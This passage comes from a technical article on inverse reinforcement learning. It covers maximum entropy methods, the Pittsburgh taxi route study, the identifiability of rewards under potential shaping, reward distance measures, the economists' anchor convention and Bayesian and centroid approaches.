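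L is also concave, because its second derivative is minus the covariance matrix of the features, and variance is never negative in any direction. It therefore has no local peaks below the highest one. This argument holds only if actions have deterministic outcomes and the reward is linear in the weights, so it fails when a neural network replaces the weighted sum.

### Two passes over the road network

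The number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can compute the model's feature counts by listing them. Ziebart and colleagues use two sweeps over the road network instead.

Suppose a driver at the first junction can take a direct road to the destination or drive to a second junction, where two roads lead to the destination. All three routes have the same total reward r. The backward pass starts at the destination with a weight of 1. It multiplies the weight by the exponential of each road segment's reward, and at each junction it adds the weights of the roads that leave it. At the first junction, the direct road has a weight of e^r and the road to the second junction has a weight of 2e^r. The probability of each turn is its share of the total weight, so 1/3 of drivers take the direct road and 2/3 go to the second junction, where they divide equally. The forward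 pass follows the drivers from the start and adds up the expected number of visits to each segment. Multiplying these numbers by the segments' features gives the feature counts for the gradient.

An older type of model sets the probability of each turn according to the best route that remains after it. At the first junction, the two turns are equally good, so the model sends half of the drivers straight on and a quarter along each of the other two routes. Routes that pass through many junctions lose probability regardless of their reward. Fitting weights to such a model therefore risks mistaking the layout of the roads for the drivers' preference.

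Each gradient step needs both passes, which together take about as much computation as solving the planning problem. A network with 900,000 transitions and routes of up to 100 segments takes about 90 million multiplications per pass. Trips to different destinations need separate backward passes, since each pass starts from the destination. Ziebart and colleagues reduced the computation in their taxi study by comparing each recorded trip only with a fixed set of reasonably good routes. This keeps the problem concave, but the weights then reflect only how drivers choose among such routes.

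### Twenty-five drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from the cabs of 25 Yellow Cab drivers for twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving. They matched the data to a map of more than 300,000 road segments and split it into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too roundabout, they used a fifth of the rest for training and kept 7,403 for testing. The model had 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They assumed that all the drivers gave these features the same weights, whatever their destination.

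The task was to predict a driver's route from its start and end points. One competing method predicted the fastest route, and another used weights that made the recorded routes score better than all the others by a margin. The turn-by-turn model was tested in two versions, one predicting its most probable route and the other predicting the route with the highest total reward under its weights.

| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log-probability of the real route |
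|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Turn by turn, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Turn by turn, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model came first on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant. It predicted the route only one to two percentage points better than the turn-by-turn model. The gain was clearer in the probabilities. The difference of 1.06 in the last column means that the maximum entropy model gave the real route almost three times the probability on a typical trip.

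The companion study, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate feature for every road segment, and trained on 80% of the trips. Its predictions shared 82.6% of the distance with the real routes, against 72.5% for the fastest route. The improvement over the first study could come from the richer features, the larger training set or both. The effect of context is easier to isolate in a different task, predicting the next turn on the way to a known destination. The model was right 91.0% of the time without context and 93.2% with it, while the best model based on past turns at the same junction reached 86.2%. The model was also clearly more accurate at guessing an unknown destination early in the trip, with an average error of 6.7 km after a tenth of the route, against 7.7 km for the best alternative model, but it no longer had this advantage by the middle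 of the trip.

These results support the claim that rewards transfer, at least within one city. The same weights predicted trips between many pairs of places, whereas the models that memorised turns had too few examples for most destinations. But nobody knows the drivers' true weights, so the test could not check whether the model had found them. Ziebart and colleagues plotted the learned costs in seconds, setting the scale by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. This makes the ratios between costs easy to read but discards their overall size, which in this model measures how consistently drivers choose the lower-cost route.

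### Actions with random outcomes

A road network is easy to model because a car that turns left ends up on the left-hand road. In many other tasks, the outcome of an action depends partly on chance, so the entropy of a trace comes from both the agent's choices and the environment. Gleave and Toyer (2022) separate these two sources in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A method that maximises their sum makes actions with unpredictable outcomes more likely, even when they are no better. If an agent can choose between a safe action with one outcome and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and all the outcomes are equally good, the sum is highest when the agent gambles two times out of three.

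The first taxi paper proposed an approximation for random outcomes that multiplies each trace's weight by the probabilities of its transitions. This corrects the case of equal rewards, but not the general case. For example, an expert might choose between a guaranteed reward of 1 and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 2. The gamble's weight is the average of e⁰ and e², which is 4.19, and the guaranteed reward's weight is e¹, or 2.72, so the model predicts the gamble 61% of the time. An expert who cared only about average reward would choose each option equally often. To fit that expert, the model would have to assign lower rewards to the gamble's outcomes.

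Maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart developed two years later, counts only the randomness of the choices:

H = E[−Σ γ^t log π(a_t | s_t)]

Each term depends only on what the agent knows when it acts. Maximising H while matching the expert's feature expectations leads to a soft-optimal policy, in which better actions are more likely but no action has zero probability. With a noise level α, it satisfies

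Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (average V of the next state)

V(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

As α approaches zero, the agent always takes the best action, and as α grows, it chooses more randomly. The taxi formula corresponds to α = 1. The learning procedure alternates between computing the soft-optimal policy for the current weights and adjusting the weights by the difference in feature expectations. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer called this the most popular formulation of IRL.

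### A gap that can run to infinity

The soft-optimal policy has a simple form in the two-state task. Both actions in a state earn the same present reward, so the choice depends only on the next state, and the log-odds of choosing B are 0.9(V(B) − V(A))/α. An agent in A and an agent in B have the same two next states to choose from, so V(B) and V(A) differ only by the present reward, which is y − x. Therefore

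log-odds of choosing B = 0.9(y − x)/α

This is much more informative than the condition y ≥ x from an expert that never errs. With α = 1, the rewards (0, 1) and (−5, −4) both predict B 71% of the time, (0, 0) predicts it half of the time, and (0, 1000) predicts it almost always. Observing that the expert chooses B in 71% of cases rules out the last two. The estimate is also less sensitive to a single mistake. In the first section, one slip after a thousand moves to B forced the conclusion that A and B were equally good. Here the same observations give a gap of log(1000)/0.9 = 7.7 between the two rewards, so B is still far better.

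However, the data determine only the gap divided by the noise. If α is 2 instead of 1, every estimated gap doubles and the predictions stay the same. The data therefore can't distinguish an expert with mild preferences and little noise from one with stronger preferences and proportionally more noise.

Suppose the analyst sets α = 1 and records twenty choices.

| Choices of B out of 20 | Gap y − x that makes the data most probable |
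|---|---|
| 18 | 2.44 |
| 19 | 3.27 |
| 20 | No finite value |

With twenty out of twenty, a larger gap always makes the data more probable, because only an infinite gap gives B a probability of exactly 1. L is still concave, but it keeps rising towards a limit that it never reaches. The gap an optimiser returns therefore depends on when it stops. It returns 5.0 if it stops when the slope per choice falls below 0.01, and 10.1 if it stops when the slope falls below 0.0001.

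The same thing happens whenever the expert's average for some feature is as high or as low as any trace allows. If no driver in the training data makes a U-turn but some of the alternative routes include one, the fitted penalty for a U-turn grows without limit. The companion taxi study was especially prone to this, since it had a separate feature for each road segment and some segments must have been missing from the training trips.

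This problem arises only with numerical rewards. If the expert chose B over A twenty times out of twenty, a ranking would put B above A, with no gap between them to increase. The problem also depends on the behavioural model, in which the expert approaches perfect consistency only as the preference grows without limit. More data help only if the expert is noisy and will eventually choose A.

### How a penalty sets the scale

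The usual remedy is a regulariser. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* subtracts a multiple of each squared weight from the objective, so that no weight grows large enough to force a perfect fit. In the two-state task with twenty choices of B, the objective becomes

−20 log(1 + exp(−0.9(y − x))) − c(x² + y²)

This has a single finite maximum for every positive c. The gap is 2.19 with c = 1, 4.16 with c = 0.1, and 6.28 with c = 0.01. The recordings are the same in all three cases, so the size of the gap depends on the analyst's choice of c. With c = 1, the model no longer matches the data exactly and predicts only about 17.6 choices of B out of 20.

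The penalty also determines the signs of the rewards. The choices depend only on the gap, and for a given gap the sum of squares is smallest when the rewards are equal and opposite. For c = 1 they are −1.10 for A and 1.10 for B, so the penalty makes A look unpleasant, as the bound did in the linear programme. A penalty on absolute values, c(|x| + |y|), gives a gap of 3.15 for c = 1 but does not determine the signs, because it is the same for every x and y with that gap as long as x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0.

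One can also fix the scale directly. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) requires weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Its behavioural model uses the values of an optimal agent instead of a soft-optimal one, but the log-odds in the two-state task are the same. The gap can then be at most 1, and with α = 1 the model cannot predict B more than 71% of the time. To fit 18 choices out of 20, the analyst has to lower α to 0.41. The noise level now reflects consistency, as the size of the rewards did before, so fixing the scale is harmless only if α can adjust to it.

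### How fast the estimates improve

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee needs four times as many traces to halve the tolerance. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report a similarly slow rate, 1/√n for n traces, in earlier bounds on the excess loss of IRL methods. They improve it to 1/n for entropy-based methods with linear rewards, so ten times as many traces guarantee a tenth of the excess loss, up to constants, instead of about a third. The excess loss here measures how much farther the model's distribution of traces is from the expert's than the best the features allow. The result holds even if no weights reproduce the expert exactly.

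They prove the same 1/n rate for the squared error in the weights. When outcomes are certain and some weights reproduce the expert, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

Three conditions limit what the theorem implies about the recovered reward. First, it assumes a bound on the length of the weight vector, which rules out infinite weights in advance. Second, it assumes that every change in the weights changes the distribution of traces. Separate weights for A and B violate this, since adding a constant to both has no effect, and the analysis then applies only to the gap between them. Third, it measures errors in proportion to the curvature of the objective, so an error in a direction where the objective is nearly flat counts for little. In the two-state task, the objective gets flatter as the expert gets more consistent, which makes the gap harder to estimate.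 By the standard large-sample formula, twenty choices from an expert that picks B 90% of the time give the gap a standard error of 0.83. For an expert that picks B 99% of the time, the same precision takes about 180 choices.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare two objectives that agree when outcomes are certain but differ when they are random. The first is the probability of the expert's recorded actions. The second is the gap, under a given reward, between what a soft-optimal agent would achieve, including its entropy bonus, and what the expert collected. The difference between the objectives is a term for the expert's good or bad luck, which averages out only over infinitely many traces. The gap objective stays convex when outcomes are random, while the probability objective can have several local optima. But the gap objective may not use data efficiently, and the researchers do not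 know whether any method is both efficient with data and practical to compute, even for small finite tasks. Their results are entirely theoretical.

Faster convergence does not settle which reward is the right one if the reward can depend on the action as well as the state. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, start from the complete soft-optimal policy and a known noise level, and show that the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

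R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + f(s) − γ × (average f of the next state)

where f can be any function of the state, apart from technical conditions. In the two-state task, one could pay the agent an extra 10 for each step in A and charge it 9 for each action that leads there, and its behaviour would not change at all. Belomestny and colleagues use a least-squares rule to select one of these rewards and prove bounds on the error of estimating it from a finite recording. They are explicit that the rule picks a representative of the fitting rewards and does not remove the ambiguity, so their estimate converges to the reward that the rule selects, which need not be the expert's.

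## Right behaviour, wrong reward: a test with ten states

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show with an experiment how ambiguous the reward remains even when the data are perfect. They generated a random task with ten states and five actions, whose reward is a table of 50 numbers, and set the discount factor to 0.95 and the noise level to 1. They then computed the soft-optimal policy for this reward and gave the learner the exact probabilities of every action and transition, so a shortage of data cannot explain any error in the learned reward.

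The learner searched for a reward table R and a list of state values v at the same time. For each state and action, it compared the expert's probability with

exp(R(s, a) + 0.95 × (average v of the next state) − v(s))

which is the soft-optimal probability if v is the value function of R. It then reduced the sum of the squared differences in 2,000 steps of a standard gradient method. Cao and colleagues ran this search from six random starting points.

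The error fell close to zero, and the learned policy differed from the expert's by something on the order of 0.0001. But the learned rewards and state values were wrong, and an analyst who could check the results only against the expert's behaviour would have judged the search successful.

### Ten free numbers

In each state, the expert's five probabilities add up to 1, so only four are independent, which gives 40 independent numbers across the ten states. The reward has 50 numbers, so the learner had ten degrees of freedom left, one for each state.

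Cao and colleagues prove that these ten numbers are the value function. Choose any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward gives the states those values and makes the expert's policy soft-optimal:

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

This is the family of rewards from the end of the previous section, with v as the free function. Adding the discounted value of the next state to this reward gives Q(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s). The sum in the soft value, α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α), is then exp(v(s)/α) times the sum of the expert's probabilities. Those probabilities sum to 1, so the soft value is v(s), as required. No other function satisfies the same equation, because discounting would shrink any difference between two solutions at every step.

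One can even set v to zero everywhere, so that R(s, a) = α log π(a | s). In the two-state task with true rewards (0, 1) and α = 1, the soft-optimal expert chooses B 71% of the time from either state, which gives a reward of −0.34 for choosing B and −1.24 for choosing A. Both states then have value 0, so an agent with this reward doesn't need to plan. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a trivial estimator. It always fits perfectly because it is only the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, scaled by α.

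### Potential shaping

Changing v changes the reward in a way that Ng, Harada and Russell had described in 1999, known as potential shaping. Assign a number Φ to each state, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. Over a whole trace, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every policy that starts in s₀ loses the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

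In the two-state task, take the true rewards (0, 1) with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| Step | True reward | Addition | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 9 − 0 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 9 − 10 | 0 |
| Move from B to A | 1 | 0 − 10 | −9 |

An agent with the shaped reward still goes to B and stays there. From A, moving to B at once is worth 9, and waiting one step first is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. From B, staying is worth 0, and going to A and back is worth −9 + 8.1 = −0.9. In both states the better choice is worth 0.9 more, as it is under the true reward. A soft-optimal agent also chooses B exactly as often under either reward.

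Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. If Φ = 50 in both states, the reward at each step changes by 45 − 50 = −5, so (0, 1) becomes (−5, −4).

The expert likes being in B under the true reward, whereas under the shaped reward it likes arriving in B, dislikes leaving, and is indifferent to staying. The same ambiguity would arise with rankings instead of numbers, since a ranking of the four steps could put both steps that start in B at the top, or put arriving at the top and leaving at the bottom. The ambiguity comes from the inverse problem itself, because an expert's choice reflects the immediate reward and the value of the next state together. Numerical rewards add infinitely many intermediate cases, one for each value of Φ(B), and the optimiser's starting point helps determine which one the analyst gets.

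### A blocked exit

Suppose an engineer stores the four shaped rewards in a robot, indexed by state and action. Someone then blocks the way out of A, so a robot that chooses "move" there stays in A. It still collects 9 for each attempt, and repeating the attempt for ever is worth 90. For a robot in B, staying is worth 0 and leaving is worth −9 + 0.9 × 90 = 72, so it leaves. Under the true reward, staying in B is worth 10 and leaving is worth 1, because the robot can't get back.

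The mistake comes from how the engineer stored the reward. The 9 was for reaching B. If the engineer had stored it by state, action and next state, the reward for a failed move would be 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the robot would stay in B. Ng, Harada and Russell's result is about rewards stored this way, and it holds for any transition probabilities as long as the discount factor stays the same. Rawat and Rust warn that rewards that fit the same behaviour can predict different behaviour under new transition probabilities. Their rewards depend only on state and action, so the two results are compatible.

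However, storing the next state as well doesn't help an observer who has to infer the reward. In the original task, every move from A reaches B, so the recordings contain no failed attempts. The observer therefore can't tell whether the expert values attempting the move or reaching B.

### Distances that ignore shaping and scale

Shaping makes the straight-line distance between two rewards misleading, as do scale and constants, which the first section covered. If each reward is a list of four numbers, in the order of the table above, the shaped reward is 13.5 away from the true one, while the reward (1, 0), which makes the agent prefer A, is 2 away. Cosine similarity, which Zhu and colleagues used, is unaffected by scale but changes with shaping, and it gives the shaped reward a score of −0.5.

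Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed a better measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in 2020. Skalse's 2025 thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes a later family of measures called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). Both kinds of measure find the distance between two rewards by converting each to a standard form that removes shaping, then removing the scale, and then comparing the results.

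One STARC distance does this with the value function V of a fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. It replaces each reward with

R(s, a) + γ × (average V of the next state) − V(s)

Shaping lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), so the potentials cancel. In the two-state task, the true and shaped rewards both become −0.45 for the two steps that end in A and 0.45 for the two that end in B. Dividing each list by its Euclidean length changes these values to −0.5 and 0.5. Every list then has length 1, so the largest possible distance between two lists is 2.

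| Reward | Straight-line distance from (0, 1) | STARC distance from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1000) | 1,413 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | 13.5 | 0 |
| (−5, −4) | 10 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | 1.4 | 1 |

The straight-line distance puts the two rewards that get the behaviour wrong closest to the truth. The STARC distance puts them furthest away.

A STARC distance of 0 guarantees the same behaviour only under the transition probabilities used to calculate it. When the exit from A is blocked, the distance between the true reward and the stored shaped reward rises from 0 to 1.75.

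EPIC removes shaping by averaging rewards over states and actions, without using transition probabilities. It then compares the resulting rewards over a set of transitions that the researcher chooses, and converts their correlation into a distance from 0 to 1. If the averages give every state and action equal weight, the distance between the true reward and the stored shaped reward is 0 when the researcher includes only the four transitions that can happen in the original task. The distance is 0.91 when the researcher also includes the four impossible ones, such as choosing "move" in A and staying there. A researcher who wants a reward to transfer therefore has to decide in advance which changes it should still work under.

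### What a second expert adds

Cao and colleagues then gave the learner a second policy, soft-optimal for the same reward with a discount factor of 0.25. From the same six starting points, the search now recovered the true reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues attribute the remaining errors, which were about a tenth as large as before, to the optimiser.

The two-state task shows why this works. Write φ for Φ(B) and keep Φ(A) at 0. Apart from constants, every reward that fits the first expert has some value of φ, with φ = 0 for the true reward and φ = 10 for the shaped one. Choosing B over A pays 0.9φ more immediately, and being in B is worth 1 − φ more than being in A. For an expert with discount factor γ and α = 1, the log-odds of choosing B are therefore

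0.9φ + γ(1 − φ) = γ + (0.9 − γ)φ

At γ = 0.9 the last term vanishes, so the first expert's behaviour contains no information about φ. At γ = 0.5 the log-odds are 0.5 + 0.4φ. An expert with the true reward would then choose B 62% of the time, and one with the shaped reward would choose it 99% of the time.

The two discount factors need to be far apart, because a reward that is unique in theory can still be very hard to estimate. If the second discount factor is 0.89, the log-odds are 0.89 + 0.01φ, and an error of 0.1 in estimating them changes φ by 10, which is the whole difference between the true and the shaped reward. If it is 0.25, the same error changes φ by only 0.15. Cao and colleagues warn that this kind of stability is important in practice because estimated policies and transitions contain errors.

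Changing the transition probabilities can also distinguish the true reward from the shaped one. When the exit from A is blocked, both actions in A have the same result, so an expert with the true reward chooses each half of the time. Under the stored shaped reward, the predicted probability of "move" is 99.99%.

Cao and colleagues give a general condition for two tasks with the same states and actions. Suppose w and w′ are functions of the state that satisfy

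w(s) − γ × (average w of the next state) = w′(s) − γ′ × (average w′ of the next state)

for every state and action, where the left side uses the first task's transitions and discount factor and the right side uses the second's. If this is possible only when w or w′ is constant, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant, or else no reward fits both. In the linear-quadratic problems that Kalman studied, with noise added and the reward restricted to quadratic functions, two different discount factors are always enough.

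Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test a computer can run. For each action, they write the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ contain the action's transition probabilities in the two tasks. They then stack the results for all the actions. With n states, the stack has 2n columns. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the rank of the stack (the number of linearly independent columns) is 2n − 1. The rank is one less than 2n because the constant remains undetermined. The test extends to any number of experts.

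Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random tasks, each with 18 states and five actions, and all of them passed this test. So did a 100-square grid in which one expert's moves were random 40% of the time and the other's 20%. A pass is less reliable when the transition probabilities are estimates, because small errors can raise the rank and make an ambiguous problem look solved. Rolland and colleagues therefore provide a stricter version of the test, with a safety margin that grows with the size of the errors.

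### Where more experts do not help

No number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the expert's actions. Economists call such a variable, like the weather, exogenous. Adding a bonus of 5 for every rainy day to the reward doesn't change the expert's choices, in any climate or at any discount factor, because the expert can't affect the weather.

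Rolland and colleagues tested this with a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The model has 400 states, so passing the test requires a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552.

The remaining ambiguity may not matter for prediction. Rolland and colleagues prove that rewards inferred from experts in two tasks produce optimal behaviour in a third exactly when observing an expert in the third task would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further. In the firm model, which met this condition, experts who faced productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 provided enough information to predict behaviour with shocks of size 0.6. In a windy grid, observing four experts under different wind patterns was enough to plan for a new pattern, although the recovered reward was still wrong. These predictions are safe as long as the agent in the new task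 has no control over the exogenous variable either, since a robot that could change the weather would do so to collect the rain bonus.

A stronger assumption can remove the ambiguity altogether. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the firm's reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the behaviour of two experts determined the weights exactly. Not even a constant was left free, because no combination of these three quantities is constant. The analyst has to find only three weights instead of 8,000 rewards, but the result depends on the assumption that nothing else affects the firm's reward.

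### When one expert is enough

A single expert with a deadline provides some of the same information as several experts with different discount factors, because it cares less about the future as the deadline approaches. If nothing has value after the last step, an expert with the true reward (0, 1) is equally likely to stay or move on that step, while an expert in A with the shaped reward almost always moves to collect the 9. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kim, Garg and colleagues, give conditions under which such an expert's behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. In a task without randomness, it is enough for the expert to be able to stay in its starting state, to be able to reach every other state, and to have at least one more step than the furthest state requires. The reward must also stay the same over time, and the analyst must know the value of each state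 at the deadline.

Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. This rules out the shaped reward, which differs between actions in the same state. The same assumption made it possible, in the previous section, to determine the gap y − x from one expert's choices and the noise level.

The assumption does not always remove the ambiguity in the reward. Suppose a night watchman works in a building with several rooms on each of two floors and must change floors at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to the reward for every room on the ground floor and subtracting 10 for every room upstairs has no effect on his choices. Cao and colleagues show that, in tasks without randomness, the ambiguity disappears, apart from a constant, exactly when a chain of links connects all the states. Two states are linked if the expert can reach either of them in one step from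 the same state. In the watchman's building, the rooms on each floor are linked to each other but not to those on the other floor.

There may also be no state-only reward that fits the expert's behaviour. In the two-state task, such a reward makes the probability of choosing B the same from either state. Only a reward that depends on actions can therefore fit an expert that chooses B 71% of the time from A and 90% from B.

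### The economists' convention

Economists use a version of IRL called dynamic discrete choice to predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust mention a study of Denmark's tax on new cars, which had been high for so long that past data were little help in predicting the effects of a lower tax. The researchers estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated the alternatives.

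In these models, a person receives the reward r(s, a) plus a random extra payoff for each action, and always chooses the action with the highest total value. The person knows the extra payoffs, but the economist does not. If the payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution, which is commonly used for extreme values, the person's choices look soft-optimal to the economist. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that this model and the soft-optimal one predict the same recordings when their noise has the same scale. So recordings of states and actions cannot show whether an expert chooses at random or has information that the observer lacks.

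The economists' usual remedy for the ambiguity is to choose one action in each state, the anchor, and fix its payoff in advance, often at zero. In Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine. This gives one restriction per state, which is exactly as many as there are free numbers. If the anchor pays 0, the value function satisfies

V(s) = γ × (average V after the anchor action) − α log π(anchor | s)

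This equation has a single solution, which then determines every other reward.

Suppose an economist observes the soft-optimal expert in the two-state task, which chooses B 71% of the time, and assumes that staying pays nothing in either state. With α = 1, the equation gives V(A) = 0.9V(A) + 1.24, so V(A) is 12.41, and V(B) = 0.9V(B) + 0.34, so V(B) is 3.41. The formula for R then gives the other two rewards:

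Moving from A to B: −0.34 + 12.41 − 0.9 × 3.41 = 9

Moving from B to A: −1.24 + 3.41 − 0.9 × 12.41 = −9

These are the shaped rewards from earlier. The seemingly harmless assumption that staying put gives zero reward leads to the same reward that makes the robot leave B when the exit from A is blocked.

Researchers disagree about how restrictive the convention is. Kang calls it "a *normalization*, not a restriction", arguing that it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can fit behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions. Kang is right about behaviour in the original task, since the anchored model can reproduce any soft-optimal policy. But the model can't represent the true reward in this example, which is 0 for staying in A and 1 for staying in B, so Rawat and Rust are right about predictions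 for a changed task.

The economist can still predict the effect of adding a known amount to any payoff if the transitions and the discount factor stay the same, because the potentials cancel as before. Suppose the government pays 2 for each step that an agent stays in A. Under both the true and the anchored reward, an agent that always takes the best action now settles in A, and the subsidy is worth 11 to an agent that starts in A and 9 to one that starts in B.

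The convention does not justify predictions about percentage changes or comparisons of welfare between states. A 50% tax on whatever an agent earns by leaving B would take 0.5 from it under the true reward, but under the anchored reward the tax would act as a subsidy, raising the reward for leaving from −9 to −4.5. Without any tax or subsidy, an agent that always takes the best action is better off by 1 in B than in A under the true reward, but worse off by 9 under the anchored reward.

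These limits do not apply if the economist has measured the anchor's payoff. An invoice for a new engine covers only part of that payoff, which also includes the cost of having the bus off the road. The economist needs to express both in the same units as the other rewards.

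## Keeping every reward that fits, and asking for more

An anchor, a bound and a penalty each pick one reward from the many that fit. Some researchers think it is a mistake to pick one in advance. They would keep the whole feasible reward set and choose only when a robot has to act somewhere new. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops this position for robots whose surroundings differ from the expert's.

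Suppose someone blocks the way from A to B in the two-state task and gives a robot in A an off switch, after which its reward is 0 for ever. The observer knows that y ≥ x and assumes both rewards lie between −1 and 1. If x is 0.5, staying in A is worth 5 and switching off is worth 0.5, so the robot should stay. If x is −0.5, it should switch off. Both values of x fit what the observer knows, so if a method returns only one fitting reward, the robot's choice depends on which one it happens to return.

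A more cautious method would guard against the worst case. If x is 1, the robot gets 9 less reward by switching off than by staying, and if x is −1, it gets 9 less by staying. The worst-case loss is the same for both choices, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Lazzati and Metelli think worst-case methods may be too conservative, and point out that they are generally hard to compute. They prefer a policy that does well on average over the set.

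### The average of the set

A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over many reward functions equals its value under the average reward function, also called the centroid. The policy with the smallest average loss is therefore the optimal policy for the centroid. We can find it by solving one ordinary planning problem, using the centroid in place of the whole set of reward functions.

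In the two-state task, the rewards between −1 and 1 with y ≥ x fill a triangle with corners (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). If every point in the triangle is equally likely, the centroid is the mean of the corners, (−1/3, 1/3). If the observer allows only rewards between 0 and 1, the centroid is (1/3, 2/3). The result now depends on the choice of prior rather than the choice of regulariser. The prior is the distribution of rewards that the observer assumes before seeing any behaviour.

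Often this choice makes no difference. Halving the first centroid and adding ½ to both numbers gives the second, so they lead to the same behaviour in any task with the same two states. The choice matters when another reward has a known value on the same scale, like the 0 for being off. The robot then switches itself off under the first centroid, where the reward for A is negative, but stays under the second, where it is positive. If the observer treats the reward for being off as unknown too, its average is 0 under the first prior and ½ under the second, and the robot switches off in both cases.

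The centroid also hides disagreement among the rewards in the set. Under the first prior, x is negative in three quarters of the triangle, so a quarter of the fitting rewards favour staying. An observer who has kept the set can see this and look for more information before letting the robot act.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir proposed averaging over rewards in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. As Lazzati and Metelli describe it, the prior gives equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1. The behavioural model allows for mistakes and makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/β), where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β is the noise level. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the recordings gives the posterior, a new weight for each reward.

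Nobody can add up these weights over all possible rewards, so the method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a guided random walk. It starts from some reward, repeatedly proposes a small change, and compares how well the old and new rewards explain the recordings. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse reward, at a rate chosen so that a long walk visits each reward roughly in proportion to its posterior weight. The average of the visited rewards approximates the centroid.

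Computing Q* takes most of the computation, because the walk has to solve a planning problem for each proposed reward. Ten thousand proposals mean solving ten thousand planning problems. Starting each one from the previous solution helps, but a large task still takes a lot of computation.

In exchange, the posterior has a finite average as long as the prior has bounds. The maximum entropy method had no finite answer for an expert that chose B all twenty times. The table gives the average gap y − x after twenty choices, with β = 1 and equal weight on all rewards within the stated range.

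| Choices of B out of 20 | Average gap, rewards from −10 to 10 | Average gap, rewards from −20 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 15.9 |

The prior matters most when the expert is most consistent, as the penalty did earlier. When the expert chooses B 18 times, the recordings rule out very large gaps, so the prior's range hardly affects the average. But after 20 choices of B, the recordings rule out only small gaps, and the average changes with the range.

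### A formula for the centre

Lazzati and Metelli avoid the random walk. If the expert's policy is deterministic, a reward fits exactly when it has the form

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (average V of the next state) + A(s, a)

where V is again a value function that the observer can choose freely. A measures how much worse each alternative is than the expert's choice, so it is zero for the expert's action and zero or negative for every other action.

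Their prior gives equal weight to all rewards whose V and A stay within fixed limits. V is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero in every state and the first two terms of the formula disappear. A averages to zero for the expert's action and to the same negative number for every other action. After a change of scale and the addition of a constant, the centroid is

1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other action

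in every state that the expert visits. Computing it takes no search and no planning. For a soft-optimal expert, the same argument leaves log π(a | s), which is the "trivial estimator" that Rawat and Rust described.

The prior matters here if the designer has reason to expect values to differ between states. If B is likely to be more valuable than A, the V terms no longer cancel, and potential-based shaping reappears.

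Lazzati and Metelli chose their limits to correct what they regard as a bias in the earlier prior. Suppose each of the four combinations of state and action in the two-state task has its own reward, equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Going to A and staying there is then optimal for 34% of rewards, and going to B and staying there is optimal for another 34%. Moving at every step is optimal for 29%, and staying in the starting state, whichever it is, is optimal for only 3%. Lazzati and Metelli argue that someone who knows nothing about the expert should consider all four policies equally likely, and they adjust the limits on V to achieve this.

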